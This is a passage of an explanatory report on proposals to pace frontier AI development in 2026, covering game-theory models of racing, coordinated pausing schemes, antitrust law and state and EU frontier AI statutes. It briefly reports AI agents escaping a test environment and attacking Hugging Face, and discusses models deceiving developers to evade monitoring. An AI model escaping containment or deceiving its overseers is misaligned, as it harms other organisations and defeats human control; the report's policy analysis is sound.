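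OpenAI and Anthropic also differed in emphasis over whether to wait for the government. Amodei was ready to open Anthropic to evaluators immediately, but he expected parts of the joint slowdown to need official support first. OpenAI's leaders leaned more towards starting without it. Altman had said in July that developers might have to pace themselves to give society time to "harden", and by September OpenAI had already held back training without an exemption or a new law. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoping for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established".

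Critics saw self-interest in the proposal. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The media scholar Dave Karpf granted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei might be sincere, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, amid talk of a $30 trillion market.

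This argument has some merit. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position suits the leader best. But it's not obvious why Altman and Musk would agree to it, unless they cared about the danger or thought that newcomers would lose even more than they would.

### The unheeded letter of 2023

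The Future of Life Institute made a similar appeal in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter.

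No major developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk signed the letter and then launched xAI that July. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but he did not present this as compliance, and nobody outside the company could have checked his claim. The letter set a start date and a minimum length for the pause, but it provided for no inspections or penalties and did not say who would decide whether a model was more powerful than GPT-4.

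Amodei still thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023. He argues that the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant extent, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he argues, give researchers something worth studying. That is a reasonable answer if the purpose of a delay is alignment research, but a delay also gives time to work on verifying agreements. Favaro and Clark wrote that earlier systems for verifying arms treaties took decades to build, and that the world does not have that long now. Six months in 2023 would not have been enough to build such a system for AI, but the work could have begun.

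### The position in early December

As of early December 2026, the companies have published neither an agreement among themselves to limit the pace of development nor a shared standard for when to slow down. The autumn's joint text was the White House accord of 29 September. Most of the rivals took part, although Greg Brockman went for OpenAI in place of Altman, as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reported. The accord sets no limit on speed, and Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump also backed more data centres at the same event.

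Anthropic has carried out its part of the first step and begun working with embedded evaluators. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moved the rest of the plan towards legislation by proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. Anthropic has taken what he calls first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

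Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In June, Anthropic had sounded more favorable, saying that the option of a temporary pause would be good for the world. The two positions may be compatible, since the June offer required verified restraint in several countries and Amodei's main worry in November was that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. But a competitor deciding whether to trust the June offer would probably notice the change of tone.

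In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's new essay a step in the right direction but disagreed about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra alignment work could do a great deal. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and that a domestic slowdown therefore cannot be enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume slowly only if negotiations fail.

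Much of the argument over pausing or pacing depends on how long alignment will take, which nobody can reliably estimate. American companies might be able to take eighteen months without losing their lead, but not ten years. If alignment needs that long, the case for a deal with China is much stronger.

### Why each company has a reason to race

A simple model from game theory would predict the companies' behaviour since September. In the model, two laboratories, A and B, must each decide whether to pause or race. The numbers below are invented and measure how good each outcome is for each laboratory, with A's first.

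| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses and 1 instead of nothing if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios used in July to describe the laboratories' position.

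A promise doesn't change any of these numbers, but a penalty can. Suppose that A and B agree to pause, that inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, and that a cheat who is caught loses L. Cheating on a partner who keeps the agreement is now worth 4 − pL on average, against 3 for keeping it. The agreement holds when

4 − pL ≤ 3, which means pL ≥ 1.

Inspectors must catch at least half of all cheating if L = 2, and at least a quarter if L = 4. If L is less than 1, the agreement fails even when detection is certain, because a cheat gains more than the penalty takes away.

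This helps explain an objection to embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because they are backed by serious government penalties. In the model, evaluators raise p, perhaps by a lot, but do not change L. Bad publicity, resignations and lost customers might make L large enough for some companies, but a government could make it large for all of them.

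The other laboratory can penalize cheating without a fine by racing for one round. The cheat then gets 1 in that round instead of 3, a loss of 2. Competitors can police each other this way without a court, as long as they expect to be dealing with each other for a while. Recursive self-improvement weakens the threat, because a laboratory that expected one secret training run to give it an unbeatable lead would have little reason to fear the next round.

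Each laboratory also has to believe that the other will comply. Take L = 4 and p = ½, and suppose that a laboratory pays the penalty only if it cheats while the other complies, because the agreement no longer holds once both have broken it. Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B complies. A expects 3q from pausing. From racing it expects 2q when B complies and 1 − q when B does not, or 1 + q in all. Pausing is better only if q is above one half. A penalty that looked large enough therefore fails when the laboratories strongly distrust each other, and inspectors are valuable for reassuring laboratories that comply as well as for catching cheating.

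The table leaves out some difficulties. There are at least five American frontier developers, and if each independently has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all five do is only 59%. Newcomers that never signed can also gain ground on the companies that did, without breaking any promise.

A developer may also believe that it is the safest one to lead. Several developers can believe this at once, though at most one can be right. The belief isn't silly, and Anthropic grew out of something close to it, but it raises the value of racing alone. If A values that outcome at 5 instead of 4, pL must be at least 2 to deter it, and with L = 2 the inspectors would have to catch every breach.

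Fear of disaster has the opposite effect. A laboratory that thinks its next model might escape or cause a disaster will value racing alone at less than 4, and if that value falls below 3, the laboratory no longer gains by racing while its partner pauses. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI who signed the July statement, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", and someone who really believes that would need little policing. His colleague Alex Zhao drew a gloomier comparison with the Manhattan Project, warning that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

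The table also leaves out the public's payoff. If two companies agree to hold back a better product, customers may lose, but everyone may gain if the product is dangerous. Competition law exists because companies cannot be trusted to decide for themselves whether such an agreement is good for the public.

### Pausing when a test finds danger

A more detailed design is three years old. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed it in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), and it ties a pause to the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. It works in five steps:

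1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses specified research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work of their own.
4. Researchers analyse the capability and put adequate precautions in place.
5. The developers resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

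The third step makes the slowdown joint. Under such a scheme, OpenAI might have told its competitors what its agents had done in the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic, Google and the rest might have stopped similar training until everyone understood the failure. Amodei asked for something like this when he wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

The arrangement encourages developers to be honest about test results. A developer that stops alone after a bad result gives its competitors an advantage, so it has a reason to test less rigorously or keep the result quiet. If a bad result stops everyone, the developer loses less by reporting it. Competitors whose own models passed would then have to stop too, and they will want to be sure that the result was genuine and that their own work is related.

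Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, from the loosest to the strictest. In the first, each developer decides voluntarily whether to pause, and only public pressure holds it to the scheme. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause under stated conditions, so one that fails to pause at least breaks an agreement. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, and a failed test at any one of them triggers a pause at all of them. The shared auditor applies one standard and sees results that competitors would never show each other, which makes cheating harder to hide. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause, so a regulator can punish violations and the scheme also binds developers that would never have volunteered.

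The third version could begin without a new statute, if competition law allowed it, and it would make breaches much easier to detect. But an auditor can only report a breach or resign. If a developer stands to gain enough by continuing, only the fourth version is likely to stop it. All four versions depend on the tests, which have missed failures before. A scheme triggered by a failed test also does nothing about a danger nobody has thought to test for.

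### The Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework

Nine days before Amodei's essay, five Democratic state legislators called on all frontier laboratories to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately. They did so in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), dated 3 September. Two of the legislators are from New York, two from Illinois and one from California, and all five had sponsored AI safety laws.

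Under the proposal, the laboratories would negotiate the terms together, and independent third parties must be able to verify that each laboratory is keeping them. The legislators leave the terms to the laboratories, saying the laboratories have the technical expertise. The framework would not replace laws. The five sponsors, who have passed laws on AI, say they are asking for the framework because AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act.

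The proposal closely resembles the second of Alaga and Schuett's versions, but it does not include their test results for triggering a pause or their thresholds for ending one. The statement also sets no penalty. The proposal's chief merit is that companies could begin at once. However, they could negotiate terms so mild that nothing slowed down, and the legislators could object only by passing another law.

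### What an agreement would have to settle

Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. None of the proposals made in 2026 specifies all three.

The trigger for a slowdown can be an event, such as an escape from a test environment, or a measured level of capability. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses a capability level, defining pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above that level. This is clearer than "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", but someone must still choose the level and how to test for it. An incident is easier to recognise, but a slowdown triggered by one comes too late to prevent that first incident.

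The end condition matters just as much, because competitors will lose money every day until they meet it. A fixed date, as in the 2023 letter, is simple, but the danger may remain when the date arrives. Bores and his fellow legislators wanted the laboratories to cooperate until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capabilities. That aim is sensible, but it includes no way to measure whether this has happened. Alaga and Schuett's thresholds are better in this respect, but they require researchers to know in advance what adequate safety would look like, and nobody yet knows this for alignment.

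The adjudicator has to rule on both questions and on accusations of cheating. A committee of the companies would know the technology, but its members would be competitors with billions of dollars at stake. A government agency would have more authority, but no agency currently has this job. An independent body could start sooner if the companies agreed beforehand to accept its decisions, even those that went against them.

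Some developers have offered to help with verification. The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm on the effects of AI, has promised to work on systems that developers could use to check on each other. Amodei named METR, which has already investigated the Hugging Face attack, as the kind of organisation that could supply embedded evaluators. Altman has offered access at OpenAI. But nobody has appointed a body to verify a joint slowdown across the industry, and evaluators inside two companies cannot see what a third is training.

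## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

The joint slowdown that Amodei proposed in September may be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and it has no general exception for products they consider dangerous. The heads of the largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace, and six days later some of their customers sued.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

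Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California and want to represent everyone in the country who pays for one of the four services, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

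The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google allege that the companies made an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026). They say the companies made most of it in public on 12 September, through Amodei's essay and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis, and they trace its origins to the July staff statement. They claim they were harmed because a subscription is worth less when the model behind it improves more slowly than it would have under competition.

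The plaintiffs object only to the companies agreeing among themselves. They accept that any company may slow its own work for safety, and that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, presented the objection partly as a matter of safety, warning that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies governed it.

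Plaintiffs will probably find it hardest to show that an agreement exists. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision, a complaint must allege facts that plausibly suggest competitors agreed to act alike, not just that they did so. On 12 September the companies' leaders endorsed an idea, but none accepted a specific limit on training or release. The July statement is also weak evidence, because it asked the government to act, and courts generally let competitors petition the government together.

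An agreement does not have to be written or secret. A court could infer one if a company publicly invites its rivals to hold back and they publicly accept. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work. This might help either side, since it could mean that OpenAI would act alone or that it had accepted the invitation.

The September reports cover only the filing, and the companies had not commented by the following day. The usual next step is a motion to dismiss, which a judge may take months to decide. An antitrust class action that survives the motion commonly lasts for years. The companies will therefore have to decide which agreements to risk long before this case settles the legal question.

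### Why a pause resembles a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits every agreement "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover a large share of ordinary contracts, so courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means that a plaintiff only has to prove that the competitors made the agreement, and the court will not consider their reasons for it.

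Courts ordinarily treat agreements between competitors to restrict output in the same way as price-fixing. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake less bread, customers pay more and have less choice, much as if the bakers had fixed the price. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause has the same form, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

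Felstead takes the rule from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The NCAA, which governs American college sport, had limited the number of football games its members could show on television. The Supreme Court observed that judges ordinarily condemn limits on output per se, because such limits are so likely to harm competition. It applied the rule of reason to the NCAA instead, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things, such as the rules of play. It still struck down the television plan. AI companies could also ask for the rule of reason, but their argument would be weaker, since they already make frontier models without agreeing on anything.

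*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a bigger obstacle, because the Court rejected a defence based on safety. The society's code of ethics banned members from bidding against each other on price. The society said that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good, so judges could not consider whether a particular industry would be safer without it. The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

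A laboratory that defended a pause by saying that racing is too dangerous would be making nearly the same argument. But the engineers' ban covered every project, dangerous or not, whereas a pause after a failed test would concern a specific hazard. The people at risk would also include many who had never bought the product. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for these reasons, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this in court.

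Losing an antitrust suit would be expensive. A successful private plaintiff collects three times the damages, other class actions tend to follow, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to. In a hypothetical case where a slowdown made each of 20 million subscriptions worth $2 a month less, the damages over a year would be $480 million, which a court would triple to $1.44 billion.

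### How the design of a pause changes the risk

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that stops by itself runs little risk. OpenAI did this in the summer and again in September. Several companies could even pause in the same week if each decided alone. The risk begins when they make their decisions depend on each other's. Anthropic's June essay stated only the company's own position, but a plaintiff could describe it as an offer.

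Coordinated pausing through a shared auditor is harder to classify. Each developer signs its own contract with the auditor and promises its rivals nothing directly, which Felstead considers easier to defend than a direct agreement. But each developer would know when it signed that a failed test at one company would stop work at the others, and courts have long recognised conspiracies in which competitors coordinate through a common partner. The companies could reduce the legal risk by making each pause depend only on that company's own results, but they would then no longer be slowing down jointly.

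A formal agreement carries the most legal risk. The companies would be agreeing to supply less, and a court might well treat that as a naked output restriction, meaning one with no purpose except to limit competition. The agreement would then be illegal per se.

The companies can't easily avoid this legal risk by designing the pause better, because the commitments and inspections that would hold them to it would also help a plaintiff in court. A written commitment proves that the companies agreed, and a duty to tell rivals about failed tests proves that they communicated. Inspection reports would show what each company had promised and whether it had complied. Felstead calls this "the real quagmire". A vague understanding would be safer in court, but it would probably not stop anyone from racing.

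### The request for an exemption

Huamani reported that Amodei, in his essay, asked the government to mediate talks between the laboratories or, failing that, to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let the companies discuss a pause but might not let them agree to one.

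The administration answered that the companies were "moat-digging", meaning that they were trying to protect their position from challengers. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, had raised the same suspicion on 15 September. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that he was giving his personal opinion and that he left AI policy to Trump. He was alarmed that companies were requesting both regulation and an antitrust exemption. New regulations could keep newcomers out of the market, while an exemption would free the existing companies from some of the pressure to compete with each other.

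Senator Josh Hawley said more bluntly that there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt "the most powerful companies in the history of the world" from antitrust law, because they could collude and stifle competition. He was also investigating OpenAI, so he was not refusing because he wanted to leave the industry alone.

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but it is a stronger objection to the regulations than to the slowdown. An agreement that limits only the companies that sign it gives newcomers a chance to catch up. It would protect the leaders if they could make outsiders obey it, or if they used their meetings to discuss prices and customers.

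Other critics think the companies don't need an exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, published short answers from unnamed antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption, though many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under current law. Another warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

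Current practice supports part of this view. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and several developers share some safety information through an industry nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also lists sharing incident reports, pooling computing power for safety work and developing common technical standards. None of these has to limit what a company produces, but a joint pause would do so by design. The Chamber's experts could therefore be right about most safety cooperation and still not have shown that a joint pause is lawful. One of these experts, citing the engineers' case, doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition at all.

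Fear of antitrust law also discourages cooperation that might be legal. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony about distillation, the practice of training a new model on another model's answers. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had needed to be cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The article's writers advised on a bill to create an exemption, so they have an interest in stressing the problem. But if companies all want a common defence against Chinese copying and still hesitate to discuss it, they will probably be even more careful about a pause.

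### Five legal routes

The government could reduce or remove the risk in five ways. They differ mainly in whether they protect the companies from anyone besides the federal agencies.

| Route | Who can grant it | Does it bind state attorneys general and private plaintiffs? | Has anyone sought it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Justice Department and FTC | No | Yes, since at least 2024 |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | No | No request reported |
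| Agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act | The president or a delegated official, with the attorney general's approval | Yes, as a defence in court | No request reported |
| Statute granting an exemption | Congress | Yes, if the companies meet its conditions; its reach over state law is less certain | Yes, in bills introduced in July 2026 |
| Statute requiring a pause | Congress | Largely, because the companies would be obeying the law | Amodei proposed a law with a speed limit in November |

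None of them would bind competition authorities abroad, so companies that sell in Europe would still have to consider European law.

The Justice Department and the FTC could issue guidance without waiting for Congress. In late 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They have since invited comments on a replacement, and several commenters asked for advice on AI safety. Anthropic had made a similar request in 2024. A useful precedent is the agencies' April 2014 statement that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats.

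In guidance on AI, the agencies could explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason instead of treating it as illegal per se. A court might find the guidance persuasive but would not have to follow it. Such guidance only describes how the agencies intend to use their own powers, so the subscribers could have filed their suit in September even if it had existed.

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. This process suits a pause quite well, because the department could examine the actual trigger, the length of the halt and the rules on sharing information. Just Security objects that an answer often takes months. That is a serious drawback in an emergency, but less of one for an agreement negotiated in advance. Even with a favourable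 letter, customers and states could still sue the companies, and the department could later change its mind.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 covers voluntary agreements between companies. If the president finds conditions that may directly threaten national defence, which includes the protection of critical infrastructure, he or a Senate-confirmed official can bring companies together to write such an agreement. The attorney general must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose.

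Companies that keep to an approved agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act have a defence against suits under federal antitrust law and similar state laws, unless they acted in order to violate antitrust law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to let competitors coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic.

That agreement was meant to get more goods to the people who needed them. A court might doubt that Congress intended the same power to cover an agreement to produce less, although the text does not limit the power to raising output. The political obstacle is larger, because the president has to start the process and Trump opposes a slowdown. He brought the companies together for the September accord, but his purpose was not to limit how fast they develop AI.

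Members of Congress were working on a statutory antitrust exemption before Amodei asked for one. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) contains a version that Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, drafted in June. The Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July prints a Senate version that Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate set it aside without a vote that day. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the bill. The defence bill would be a promising vehicle because Congress treats it as one that must pass.

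On 23 July Schiff and Banks introduced a separate bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Latta sponsored it in the House. The sponsors presented it mainly as a defence against distillation by foreign adversaries, which may help it win support from members who dislike the idea of slowing down. But it also covers agreements to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI.

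Under the bill, companies could make such an agreement only to reduce one of six listed risks. These include help with biological or cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over a model. Self-improving AI would count if it created a substantial risk of such harm. A general slowdown to protect jobs or give society time to adapt would not qualify. Before the delay began, the companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. They would not need approval, and the public would not see the notice.

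If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct served other ends. That could be hard, and a plaintiff's lawyer would surely quote Amodei's remark about keeping commercial advantage.

The bill gives companies more protection than the defence amendment did. The amendment covered only exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay, and the attorney general could remove the protection by determining that the companies were behaving unreasonably. The bill covers the agreement itself. To stop a pause that meets the bill's conditions, the attorney general would have to show a court that it was likely to increase the listed risks overall. The bill's explicit ban on price-fixing and dividing up markets applies only to its clause on sharing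 information, not to its clause on joint delays. Companies that used a delay to fix prices would probably still fail the bill's exclusive-purpose test, but Congress could easily extend the ban to joint delays.

The exemption also appears to cover state law, because the bill uses the definition of antitrust laws from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which includes state laws that are consistent with the federal ones. A state attorney general might argue that a stricter state law falls outside that definition, and a court would have to decide.

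Congress could pass a statute requiring developers to stop when their models reach a stated level of capability. This would largely remove the antitrust objection, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. A statute would also answer part of Ferguson's complaint, since public officials would set the limit instead of the companies that profit from it.

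A state might also be able to shield an agreement to slow down from federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court exempts anticompetitive conduct if a state has clearly adopted it as policy and actively supervises it. The Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework would not meet that test, because the laboratories would write the terms and no state agency would supervise their conduct. A state law that set the terms and had a state agency enforce them would have a better chance of qualifying.

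## Laws already passed in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and the European Union's AI Act also covers such models. None of these laws lets an official order a developer to stop training. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. The three state laws give officials no such power. They mainly require developers to write down their safety practices, follow them and report serious failures.

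| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | Duties August 2025; Commission's powers August 2026 |
| **Training compute** | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^25 FLOP |
| **Revenue threshold for the main duties** | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
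| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| **Outside audit** | No | No | Yearly | The Commission can evaluate a model itself |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Who seeks or imposes it** | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
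| **Can anyone order a halt to training?** | No | No | No | No |
| **Can anyone order a developer to withhold a model?** | No | No | No | Yes, within the EU |

### What the three states require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). New York later rewrote its law to match, and Illinois built on both. All three laws count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the compute threshold by splitting training into stages.

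Most of the duties in California's SB 53 fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights and incident response. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk.

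SB 53 also covers unreleased models. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. This requirement can cover a prototype like the one in the Hugging Face attack, but the company writes the summaries itself, and they are confidential.

The three state laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition does not cover rapid automation of AI research by itself, although the developers'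 calls for restraint were largely about that.

The laws also let companies decide most of what goes into a framework. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects but sets no minimum level of safety, so a weak framework is lawful as long as the company follows it.

A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must still report serious incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with few sales that spent investors' money on a huge training run could therefore violate these requirements without facing a fine under the law.

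### Whether a state can order a stop

Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the attorney general can sue for fines. The law does not let either of them halt a training run, delay a release or order a developer to fix a fault.

New York assigns oversight of frontier AI developers to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad. The office can add reporting and publication duties, such as on what a company does after an incident. But the statute does not mention a power to order a company to stop, and a court would probably be sceptical if the office tried to create one by regulation.

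Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and the office has no stated ground for rejecting it because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs. Illinois has nearly the same clause, administered by its emergency management agency. Either legislature could turn the filing into a licence by adding a safety condition, but neither has.

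The laws could still restrain a developer indirectly, because all three make it an offence for a large developer to break its own safety framework. If OpenAI, for example, ignored its rule on safeguards for "Critical" models, California could fine it. A voluntary promise to stop therefore becomes a legal duty for as long as it remains in the company's framework.

A company can also change its framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Under any of these laws, Anthropic could therefore have dropped its unconditional promise to pause, as long as it explained the change afterwards.

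In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI said that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows a weakness in enforcing rules that companies write for themselves, because a company can benefit from its own unclear wording.

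### New York's original ban on dangerous releases

New York's legislature passed a much stronger bill in 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to National Law Review. The attorney general could have sought fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as well as an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something), according to the law firm Willkie (2025). A judge could therefore have blocked the release of a model that violated the bill.

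Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memorandum, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replace the original article with one based on California's law. They remove the ban and the injunction and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level.

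Hochul had a point about specificity, because a developer can't easily predict what a court would consider an unreasonable risk from a technology that nobody fully understands. But courts routinely apply standards of reasonable care to new products, and the legislature could have defined the risk more precisely instead of removing the ban.

The rewrite also narrowed the law's scope. The original bill covered cheaper models trained on a frontier model's output if that training cost more than $5 million. The final version covers them only if they cross the 10^26 threshold themselves.

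Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) described the governor's first proposal as a complete rewrite but reported that legislative leaders had strengthened it. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also notes that the final version dropped language requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which would have been hard to prove.

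AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) summarises the original ban as a prohibition on deploying dangerous models, so even that ban would have let companies continue training them.

### How a state would learn of a breach

The states rely mainly on developers to report their own failures, and they define a reportable failure narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is injured. Harm also counts if it results from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The only other category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

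It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the deception category is the only one likely to apply. California could argue that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls when they escaped a test environment and attacked another company. OpenAI could reply that the agents exploited a technical flaw and did not deceive anyone. If the attack qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August.

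The public could not easily check whether a company had filed such a report, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals each year, starting by 1 January 2027. The confidentiality sensibly protects security details, but until the first totals are published it also hides how well the reporting system works.

California and Illinois protect employees who work on safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. In California, these employees can sue over retaliation and ask a court to block it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final law left out whistleblower protections and outside audits.

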